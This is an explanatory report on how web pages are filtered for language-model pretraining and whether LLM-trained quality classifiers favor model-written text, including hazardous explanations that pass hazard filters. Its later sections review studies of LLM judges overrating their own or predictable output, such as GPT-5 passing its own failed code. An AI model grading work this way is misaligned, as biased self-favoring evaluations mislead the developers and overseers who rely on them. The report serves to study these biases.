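# Do language-model-trained quality filters favor machine-written explanations, including hazardous ones, in web training data?

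## How web pages are chosen for training, and the question this raises

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and at each token (a word or part of a word) the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining this way and treats most other techniques as ways to use what the model has learned.

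The choice of text therefore matters, but pretraining takes too much of it for people to write, label or review by hand, as the Mozilla researcher Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, so developers select it automatically. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has been storing public web pages since 2008 and gives them away in snapshots, or crawls, of three to five billion pages each. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used some filtered version of this archive.

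Common Crawl holds only part of the web. Its crawler favors sites that many other sites link to, and some large publishers block it. Common Crawl also deliberately curates very little, because some uses of the data, such as measuring hate speech, require that unwanted material be left in. Model developers therefore have to decide which pages are fit for training.

### From crawl to corpus

Pipelines for choosing web pages for training largely share the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing Common Crawl data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a good example because it gives counts for nearly every step.

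The team started with 104 web crawls running through the end of 2024. Crawls store pages as HTML, so a parser first stripped out the markup and kept the readable text. Rules then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, were highly repetitive, or contained stock spam phrases. A small classifier identified the language of each page, and the team kept only English. They then removed exact copies, followed by near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and finally long passages that recurred across pages.

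| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based cleaning and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Overlap between crawls helps explain the large drop when exact copies are removed. According to Baack, Common Crawl had already fetched about half of the addresses in each crawl for earlier ones, and this team combined 104 crawls.

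None of these steps evaluates a page's meaning. Rules that count symbols and repeated lines catch broken pages, but there is no particular reason to expect them to catch fluent model-written text (text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote). It is fairly safe to infer that removing duplicates probably does little to it either, because near-copy detection compares wording and a rewrite changes the wording. For example, if a site owner has a model paraphrase one encyclopedia article twenty times, all twenty versions may well reach the next step as separate documents.

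In that next step, quality scoring, a classifier small enough to run on billions of pages gives each page a score. The simplest method is to keep every page that reaches a set threshold and discard the rest. *Olmo 3* instead sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic by score, and divided each ranking into 20 tiers. It then included pages from the best tiers several times, which developers call upsampling. In the example it plots, the bottom 40% of a topic is discarded and the top 5% appears seven times, the maximum allowed. When data were scarce, this worked better in its experiments than including each page in the top quarter once.

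After these steps, 3.15 billion distinct web pages contributed to the final corpus, roughly one for every eighty documents at the start. They supplied about three quarters of the corpus's 5.9 trillion tokens. Selection depended on topic balance as well as the quality score. The score also affects how many times each included page is repeated in training.

### What the two filters look for

Developers define "quality" in these pipelines only through the examples they use to train the filter. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish curated text from raw Common Crawl. The curated text came from Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages that people had linked to on Reddit. A page scored well if its words resembled those of the curated text, and the method did not check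 whether the page was true or useful.

The team did not use a hard threshold. It drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score

Brown and colleagues wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages, plus a few unlike the reference text. With the shape parameter they chose, 9, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)⁻⁹. A page that scores 1 is always kept. The chance is about 42% at a score of 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, which made up 60% of the training mix. They also gave the curated sources extra weight, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered crawl.

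Later developers used the same method with different examples. The *Olmo 3* classifier's examples of good text come from ELI5, a set of plain-language answers written by Reddit users, and from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, three collections that consist largely of chatbot output or conversations with chatbots. So a widely used kind of filter is now trained partly on model-written text as an example of good writing. Researchers have to measure whether this makes the filter score model-written web pages higher, since it might be responding to the question-and-answer format or the subject matter.

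FineWeb-Edu is a version of Common Crawl filtered with a small classifier. The classifier is trained to predict the grades that a large language model, the rater, gave a sample of pages for educational value.

A hazard filter removes pages that contain dangerous knowledge, regardless of how well they are written. The 2025 project Deep Ignorance did this with weapons-relevant biology. Not every pipeline has such a filter. The web steps that *Olmo 3* lists include a blocklist for spam and adult sites but no filter for hazardous knowledge. In 2024, Baack complained more broadly that the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl use simple techniques that often target pornography and boilerplate but leave plenty of other problematic material in place.

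The two filters can disagree about a page even when both work as intended. A quality classifier that rewards educational writing should give a high score to a clear, well-organized account of a dangerous biological technique. Only the hazard filter is meant to exclude such a page, and if it misses the page, no later step in the pipeline checks for the hazard.

### When machine-like text was bad text

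In 2020 it was reasonable to assume that quality filters would keep model-written text out. The best evidence came from *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), in which Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran two detectors of machine-written text over 500 million English pages from Common Crawl. One was OpenAI's neural network trained to recognize the output of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The other measured how highly GPT-2 ranked each word on the page among its predictions. Neither detector was trained on quality labels.

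To test the detectors, the team took pages from the bottom, middle and top of each detector's range, 105 in all, and had two people grade the language from 0 (incomprehensible or illogical) to 2 (reasonably well written). Pages that the detectors rated as likely machine-written tended to get low grades. The correlation between the detector's implied quality score and the human grades was 0.74 for OpenAI's detector and 0.71 for the other detector. For a classifier trained to recognize spam, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.50.

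Those correlations make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. The pages came from three thin slices, each half a percent wide, two of them at the extremes, and a detector will nearly always do better on extremes than on ordinary pages. When the team read the highest-scoring pages, it found text that seemed to have been translated from English into another language and back, sites selling student essays, strings of keywords meant to fool search engines, and long hidden passages of pornographic nonsense. Machines surely produced some of this, though not necessarily neural language models. The detectors had picked up incoherence, which went together with automation on the web of 2019.

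Current models do not write like that. One way to see the change is through perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it for a text of N words as

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Their example is a language with three words, red, green and blue. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of exactly 3, as though the model were choosing among three equally likely words every time. A model that expects red 80% of the time, and the other two 10% each, finds the same text less surprising, and the perplexity falls to 1.89. Perplexity therefore belongs to a text and a model together. The same page can be predictable to one model and surprising to another.

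By this measure, recent model output tends to be more predictable than human prose. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reported an average perplexity under GPT-2 of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, on 200 samples. The spread was wide (12.2 and 19.3), so the two groups overlap a great deal. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, found that a crude perplexity cutoff did worse than chance because it labeled human writing as machine-written. That test used text from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both now old models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compared stories that people and a set of current models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human text was again less predictable, whichever model was used to measure it.

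Predictable text is not necessarily good, however. In that comparison, the human stories beat the models' on every narrative measure except one. The perplexity results support only the claim that a filter that throws out garbled text will no longer throw out model-written text along with it. Any evidence that filters prefer model-written text has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument in four claims

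The worry about hazardous explanations needs four things to be true, and each could turn out false.

1. *Raters favor model-written text.* When a large language model grades pages, model-written ones get higher grades than human-written ones of equal worth. This fails if the grades simply follow the content.
2. *Classifiers inherit the preference.* The small classifier that imitates the rater sees only a sample of its grades and has far less capacity, so it may pick up the rater's taste in subjects and lose its taste in style. It could also exaggerate the style, if style is the easier thing to learn.
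3. *The crawl holds enough model-written text for selection to matter.* A strong preference has little effect on the corpus as a whole if there is hardly anything for it to act on. The current share of such pages is a matter of measurement, and crawls from before 2020 will be of little help.
4. *Some hazardous explanations pass the hazard filter and then gain weight.* If the hazard filter catches nearly all of them, or if the ones it misses are too muddled to score well, there is nothing left for the quality classifier to promote.

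The claims depend on each other to different degrees. A classifier that learns directly from chatbot conversations, like the one in *Olmo 3*, could favor model-written pages without any rater, so the preference might exist even if the claim about raters is wrong. The claim about hazards can also hold partly by itself, because quality filtering also favors a clear explanation of a dangerous technique that a person wrote twenty years ago. Model-written text would add volume, because a model can produce clear explanations of nearly anything at almost no cost.

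If model-written pages score well because they are clearer, a quality classifier that prefers them is working as intended, and the preference is not unfair. The concern about hazards remains, because a dangerous page with a high score is just as likely to enter the corpus whether or not it deserves that score.

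## How a language model's ratings become a filter for the whole web

Running a large language model over billions of pages would cost too much, so developers have it grade a sample and train a cheaper model to imitate those grades. Meta did this for Llama 3 and Microsoft did it for Phi-3, but neither company released its filter. The best-documented public version is FineWeb-Edu, built in 2024 by a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

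### From 460,000 grades to 1.3 trillion tokens

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from FineWeb, their cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one early 2024 snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, grade each page's educational value from 0 to 5. They also tried two Mistral models, and pooling the grades of all three. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's longer web report, Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results, though the report does not define reliability.

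The cheap model has two parts. The first is Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an embedding model, which turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team froze this part, meaning that training left it unchanged. On top of it they fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of the graded pages, and they held back the other 50,000 for checking. The whole classifier fits on one line:

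predicted grade = w · e(page) + b

Here e(page) is the list of numbers, w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b. The team rounded each prediction to a whole number from 0 to 5 and kept the pages at 3 or above, so a raw prediction just over 2.5 was enough to keep a page.

On the held-back pages, the classifier's decisions to keep or discard reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that the rater also graded 3 or higher) with recall (the share of pages graded 3 or higher that the classifier kept):

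F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, Llama 3 would have graded about 18% of the kept pages below 3. That is decent agreement for such a simple classifier. But Penedo and colleagues treated Llama 3's grades as the correct answers, so any mistake the classifier shares with Llama 3 counts as correct in the 82% score. The score also covers all pages together, so a classifier could reach 82% and still rate model-written pages half a grade too high.

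Running the classifier over all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. Filtering removed 92% of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens. The team also released a looser version with a threshold of 2, which holds 5.4 trillion tokens, so more than a quarter of FineWeb's tokens are on pages with a rounded score of exactly 2, one point below the stricter cutoff. If the classifier scored one style of writing even slightly higher, many more pages in that style could pass the filter.

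The developers had good reasons for the filter. They trained two small models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Thresholds above 3 raised scores further on tests like these, but Hugging Face reports that they significantly lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense.

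### Only the opening counts

Snowflake-arctic-embed-m accepts at most 512 tokens, which is somewhat under 400 words of English. The classifier drops everything after that, so it grades a long page only on its opening.

The longer a page is, the more of its text falls outside the filter's window, which covers perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 characters of English. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind a public benchmark of data-selection methods, reports an average of 2,901 characters per page for 900,000 raw crawl pages run through the text extractor FineWeb uses. The last few paragraphs of an average page therefore fall outside the window, as does more than nine tenths of a 5,000-word tutorial.

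A page can therefore pass because of a tidy introduction, whatever follows it, and a good article with a slow, anecdotal start can fail. Model-written articles often begin by defining their subject, so the window may help them, but that is a guess. Technical detail about hazardous subjects normally comes after the general introduction, so in a long page it has no effect on the quality score.

### What the prompt rewards

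Llama 3 graded the pages by a prompt with five criteria, each worth one point. The prompt asks for a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. The team found that this additive scale worked better than asking for one overall rating. The criteria mix two things, what a page is about and how well it presents it:

| Point | Subject matter | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | No demand; advertisements are acceptable |
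| 2 | Some elements pertinent to education, even if superficial | No demand; disorganized and incoherent writing is acceptable |
| 3 | Key concepts relevant to school curricula | Coherence |
| 4 | Substantial content at grade-school level, possibly with exercises and solutions | Clear and consistent style, focus, little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Thorough insight, with nothing complex or non-educational | Detailed reasoning in an easy style |

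A page can earn its first two points on subject matter alone. Coherence first counts at the third point, which is also where the team set the cutoff. Although a 3 is enough for a page to be included, grades of 4 and 5 still shape the classifier because the regression is trained on the full range of grades. Pages with a 4 or 5 shift the weights toward the features that set them apart. According to the prompt, these include a clear, consistent, textbook-like style, which is how current chat models write by default.

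In the prompt, Penedo and colleagues also told the rater to judge how useful a page would be for teaching up to grade school, because they did not want it to favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. The criteria for the top two points rule out advanced concepts. The criterion for the third allows them as a limitation, and Hugging Face says the cutoff of 3 let some high-level pages through. So a hazardous procedure written up as a journal article should score rather badly, while an unhurried tutorial for beginners on the same procedure could plausibly reach 3.

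The criteria don't cover who wrote the page, whether its facts are right, whether it cites anything, or whether the knowledge is dangerous. A rater may lower a page's score for an error it detects, since errors make for bad teaching, but the prompt contains no instruction to look for errors.

When Penedo and colleagues grouped samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic, they found that the filter had strongly favored education, history and culture over business, entertainment and travel. The filter also made informal writing scarcer in the training data. In their tests, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 29.9 on Reddit posts, compared with 23.8 for one trained on FineWeb (lower is better). On research papers, the FineWeb-Edu model did better, at 23.4 against 32.3. These results alone do not show that the filter prefers model-written text, because a filter that selected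 only schoolbooks would have had the same effect even if the web contained no model-written text.

### A filter trained on examples

The DataComp-LM (DCLM) team trained its classifier on examples of good and ordinary text, without grades. It used fastText, a small program that represents a page by averaging learned vectors for its words and, in this case, its pairs of neighboring words. Such a classifier processes the whole page but keeps almost no information about word order, so in effect it scores the page's vocabulary.

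The team trained the classifier on 400,000 examples. The 200,000 negative examples were random web pages. Of the 200,000 positive examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and the other 100,000 came from ELI5, a Reddit collection in which the team joined each question to its top-voted answer. A page's score is the predicted probability that it belongs to the positive class, and the team kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

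*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as synthetic, so about half of this classifier's positive examples are model-written. The negative examples are ordinary web text, probably written mostly by people. If model-written text has a recognizable vocabulary, training directly rewards the classifier for detecting it. The other half of the positive examples, from ELI5, pushes the classifier toward the chatty prose of Reddit instead.

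The unusual choice of examples paid off. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on data that it had filtered with different positive classes, and averaged their accuracy over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 means guessing:

| Positive examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
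| Pages linked on Reddit alone | 34.7 |

Moving from Wikipedia to OpenHermes and ELI5 changes the format (to questions and answers), the subjects and the authorship all at once, so the experiment cannot show whether model-written examples make better filters. Format seems to matter. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the classifier and examined pages with a predicted probability of 0%. Many were well-formed and informative, and the paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text that is not in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

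DCLM also tested direct grading by a language model, prompting Mistral-7B-Instruct to judge whether a text was well structured, informative and free from harmful content. In small-scale tests, this method scored 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the fastText classifier and 27.5 for data with no such filter. The team dropped it because of the cost.

### Several classifiers, or several scores

The two kinds of filter agree in rejecting most pages, but they seldom keep the same ones. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over one crawl from 2021 for *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Between them, the classifiers rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but they agreed on only 10.1% of these.

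Su and colleagues took this as a reason to combine classifiers. They reused the FineWeb-Edu sample of 460,000 pages and had two other models grade it for educational value, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct and Nvidia's own Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. They fitted one regression to each set of grades, on top of the same Snowflake embedding, and added the DCLM classifier as the third. (They left out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, because its labels came from Llama 3.) Each classifier ranked all pages and sorted them into 20 equal tiers, from 0 to 19. A page's final score was the highest of its three tiers:

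final tier = max(tier₁, tier₂, tier₃)

Each classifier's top tier holds 5% of pages. Combining the three classifiers put 12.6% of the tokens in tier 19, close to the 15% expected if their top tiers shared no pages.

Taking the maximum of the classifiers' scores preserves an upward bias that only one classifier has, while an average would dilute it. If the DCLM classifier overrates pages that resemble chatbot answers, those pages land in the top tier even when both regressions put them in the middle.

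Nvidia tested each of the 20 tiers by further training a partly trained model on a mixture in which that tier made up about a third of the data. It compared the models on nine tasks and used the results to regroup the tiers into five quality levels. This method checks whether a tier is useful on average, so it would not detect a group of overrated pages inside a good tier.

In a more recent design, *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label each document on 18 properties instead of giving it a single score. The properties include writing quality, educational value, depth of reasoning, information density, commercial bias and content safety, so a developer can select for deep reasoning without also selecting for polished prose. The models accept up to 64,000 tokens, enough for nearly any web page in full. When the team labeled 10,000 documents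 from each Nemotron-CC quality level, they found pages with thin content or heavy marketing even in the highest level.

Based on the team's own speed figures, running its largest model (4 billion parameters) over a collection the size of FineWeb would take roughly 80,000 hours on an H100, compared with 6,000 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

The labels still come from language models. Several leading models annotated the training documents using an 8,000-word manual, and the team measured success by agreement with another model, Gemini 3 Pro. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could hide errors that all these models share, and that language models tend to favor text that resembles their own. They had not yet tested whether filtering by these labels produces a better model. None of the 18 properties covers factual accuracy or machine authorship. One covers harmful content,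 but the commercial models' safety filters sometimes prevented them from annotating problematic documents, so people had to label a small subset by hand.

### What pipelines do with a score

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cutoff. FineWeb-Edu uses an absolute cutoff, keeping every page that scores at least 3, while DCLM uses a relative one, keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages. If the web gains many model-written pages that score well, an absolute cutoff adds them to the corpus and still keeps the human-written pages that passed before. Under a relative cutoff, if the developer recomputes it on the new crawl, the new pages push out some of the pages that passed before. These effects are deduced from the rules, not measured.

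Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's corpus for Olmo 3, uses the score more finely. It ranks pages within each topic, and how often a page appears in training depends on its rank. The classifier that scores the pages follows the DCLM recipe but adds two more chatbot collections to the positive examples.

The institute first decided each topic's share of the corpus. It trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters each on different topic mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software. For each topic, the institute then drew a curve that sets the number of copies of a page at each quality rank. The area under the curve has to match the topic's share of the corpus, with at most seven copies of any page.

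Suppose a topic's target number of training tokens equals the number it contains, and all its pages are the same length. If the top 5% of pages appear seven times each, they make up 35% of the training tokens on that topic. A flat cutoff, like the one used for FineWeb-Edu, treats a page that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. Upsampling repeats the highest-rated pages, so a filter's preference that lifts pages from good to excellent can greatly increase their share of the training data.

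Ranking pages within topics also changes what the score measures. Across the whole web, much of the variation in a quality score comes from subject, such as the difference between a recipe blog and a physics lesson. Among physics pages the subject is nearly constant, so format and style probably decide more of the ranking. Topic-specific thresholds are a sensible fix for a filter that discards travel pages but keeps history pages, though they may also strengthen a bias in style. This effect on style bias is an inference and would need a test.

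Scores also affect when a model trains on a page. In its final training phases, DCLM switched to a mixture of 70% web text, selected with a stricter cutoff, and 30% mathematics. The Allen Institute follows its main run with a short second stage of 100 billion tokens, 22% of which come from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl. A top-scoring page can therefore appear several times in the main run and again near the end of training.

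Nemotron-CC uses quality scores in two more ways. Its developers found that the usual cleaning rules removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they exempted high-scoring pages from those rules. They also used the score to decide how a language model should rewrite each page. The model rewrote low-scoring pages in a cleaner, Wikipedia-like style and produced up to five kinds of text from high-scoring pages, including summaries, lists of facts, and question-and-answer pairs. The 451 billion tokens of high-scoring text yielded 1.5 trillion tokens of new text, more than three times as much. The developers did not check the rewrites for factual accuracy. They were adding model-written text deliberately, and their method multiplies whatever content the classifier favors.

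### Where a preference for model-written text could enter

There are four places to look, and a filter need not be exposed at all of them.

- **The prompt.** If it rewards clear, consistent, textbook-like prose, and models write such prose more reliably than people do, model-written pages will get higher grades even from a perfectly fair rater.
- **The rater.** Self-preference, a rater's tendency to overrate its own output, could add to whatever the prompt already does. The choice of rater clearly matters in general. Nvidia's two regressions shared the same pages and the same embedding, but the one trained on Mixtral's grades classed 9% of the text as high quality and the one trained on Nemotron's grades 14%. Those figures do not reveal how either treats model-written pages.
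- **The positive examples.** DCLM's are about half model-written, and later developers have gone further. *GneissWeb* (2025) runs the DCLM classifier alongside another whose positive examples are synthetic text and pages that a language model graded as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes synthetic textbook-style content among its positive examples, and then retrains the classifier in rounds on its own earlier decisions. Retraining of that kind could strengthen a bias that was slight at the start.
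- **The embedding.** FineWeb-Edu and two of Nvidia's three classifiers can use only what the frozen Snowflake model passes on. Since their score is a weighted sum, the average gap between model-written and human-written pages, before rounding, is

average gap = w · (ē_model − ē_human)

where ē_model and ē_human are the average embeddings of the two groups. Suppose the embedding places model-written pages close to textbooks. The gap can then be positive even if the rater showed no preference, because the weights that reward textbooks reward their neighbors too. If instead the embedding records a page's subject and loses its style, the gap on pages about the same subject shrinks toward zero, however strongly the rater preferred the style.

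## Why language models tend to rate model-written text highly

A language model may give a model-written page a high grade because it overrates its own output (self-preference). It may also overrate text from any language model, including models unrelated to it. Or the page may be good and deserve the high grade. Studies often measure a mixture of these and call all of it self-preference.

For a web filter, an undeserved preference for model-written text in general matters most. Suppose a rater overrates all model-written pages by g points on average, and adds another s points when it wrote the page itself. If it wrote a share f of the model-written pages, then

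average undeserved gain = g + f × s

In a hypothetical example, if a rater adds half a point to its own pages but wrote only 4% of the model-written pages, it raises the average score of model-written pages by 0.02 points. In FineWeb-Edu, f was practically zero because Llama 3 graded pages from an early 2024 crawl, and Meta did not release Llama 3 until April of that year. Research on self-preference is therefore relevant to such a filter mainly for what it shows about causes. If raters favor their own text because of something that most model-written text shares, g is probably positive too.

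### How much of the preference is earned

Strong models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers: math problems, multiple-choice academic questions, and short programming tasks. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each comparison ran twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because raters often favor an answer for its position.

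Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often (the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.82), and that preference was usually correct. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own. When its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong. On tasks like these, most self-preference is justified, and the rest occurs when the rater's own answer is wrong.

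Even that part may have little to do with authorship, since a model that could not solve a problem is badly placed to grade solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the rater's own answer was the worse one, swapped in an equally poor answer from another model, and ran the comparison again:

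self-preference = P(rater picks its own poor answer) − P(rater picks another model's equally poor answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained, and it varied by model. On academic questions, Llama-3.3-70B, a later relative of the FineWeb-Edu rater, gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being the better answer, 23 percentage points more than it gave equally wrong answers from other models. Several smaller models showed no self-preference.

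This result is limited as evidence about web filters. The substitute answer also came from a language model, so the subtraction cancels any preference the rater has for model-written text in general. A rater that overrated every model's prose by the same amount would score zero. Roytburg and colleagues' method therefore cannot detect g, although their results give good reason to think s is small.

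To explain the other 90%, they suggest that a rater may guess or rely on shallow cues when a question is beyond its ability. This is also a little worrying for a filter, because a rater that grades web pages on every subject will sometimes face material it can't judge well, and fluent, orderly prose is an obvious cue to rely on. That is a guess about page grading, though, since their experiments used only answers to set tasks.

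### Familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposes that raters favor text with low perplexity, meaning text they can predict well. This would make g positive. A model predicts its own output especially well, so it would prefer that output. It would also favor predictable text by anyone else.

They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. Their measure compares how often a rater agrees with people in two situations:

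bias = P(rater picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(rater picks the other answer, given that people did)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, is its bias score, the highest of eight raters. Three weaker models had negative scores. GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias, because people preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 cases, and the two answers may well have been closer in quality in the other 278.

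The team then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. This part covers six open models, because the necessary probabilities are not available for OpenAI's models. Four of the six favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. After accounting for perplexity, whether the rater had written the answer made little difference for those four. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which the team added later, also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

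Model output tends to be more predictable than human prose, so this account implies that language models generally rate it higher. The experiment did not test this implication, because both answers in every Chatbot Arena pair came from models.

Three studies from 2026 complicate the account. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write code, answer medical questions and follow formatting instructions. The same models then marked the answers one at a time against yes-or-no criteria. For code and formatting, a program could check each verdict. The measure compares error rates:

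ratio = (share of its own failures that a rater passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the most extreme case, GPT-5, when judging, passed 38% of the criteria that its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for code by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which could inflate the ratio, but it stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands when the team compared answers of similar difficulty.

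Pombal and colleagues could compute perplexity for nine of the raters. For each one, they sorted all the answers by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should fall to about 1 among equally predictable answers. Only the most predictable quarter gives usable figures, because the raters' own answers rarely fell in the others. The table also shows results from a separate test in which each rater had to guess whether it had written an answer.

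| Task | Ratio in the most predictable quarter (95% interval) | Ratio for own answers the rater identified as its own | Ratio for own answers it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, self-preference clearly survived the matching. On the formatting instructions it disappeared, as Wataoka and colleagues would predict. HealthBench is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests, because the nine raters' ratios there averaged about 1.0 before any matching, which left hardly any self-preference for familiarity to explain. A quarter is also a wide band, so a rater's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within it.

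So familiarity does not fully explain why raters favor their own answers, at least on code. But the matching test does not measure whether raters score predictable answers from unrelated models too highly, which is the bias that would carry over to a web filter.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and each did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a 7-point scale without being told which model had made them. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. The gap between models' ratings of their own and others' selections was 0.003 points after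 the team adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each rater, and excluded two raters that gave nearly everything the same score.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. The argument seems weak. They did not measure perplexity, and every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, so they did not test any model's own prose. A preference for certain story ingredients differs from a preference for smooth, predictable sentences, and only the latter would plausibly raise an arbitrary web page's rating.

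In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely raters' preferences follow perplexity. The raters chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, and the two answers were sometimes in different languages. The correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The language of the answer explained some of the remaining variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

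However, they deliberately kept most differences in style out of their perplexity figures. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each exam answer in the rater's style, then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They also warn that noise in this procedure may make perplexity look less important than it is. We can therefore learn little from the weak correlation about the effect of familiar style, which is what matters for model-written web pages.

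Even a weak correlation can also have a large effect on which pages pass a strict threshold. In an invented example, page grades follow a bell curve, a filter keeps the top 8%, and grades correlate with predictability at 0.3. Pages one standard deviation more predictable than average would then have grades 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, on average. If their grades have the usual spread, about 13% of them would pass, compared with 8% of all pages.

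### Recognizing its own work

The main alternative to familiarity as an explanation is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from other text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer a text because they wrote it. They count a preference as self-preference only if people judge the texts equally good. A model's preference for its own output rose linearly with its ability to recognize that output. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they used prompts and further training to change how well models recognized their own output. They also trained models on other properties that might have explained the link.

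Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. The table shows that raters scored code answers too high when they identified them as their own and somewhat too low when they did not. The difference was small for formatting instructions.

Self-preference has replicated less well in the original setting, news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison, using GPT-5 to judge which summary was better. When a summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave it about 20 points less probability of being better if it was their own than if another model had written it. The samples were small, with 59 to 173 summaries per test, but this result is the opposite of self-preference.

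Telling a rater whose work it is grading can change the grade. In the second part of their experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled each selection as either the rater's own or another language model's, and the labels were true half the time. Raters scored a selection 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when told it was their own than when told it was another model's. Who had actually made the selection changed the score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

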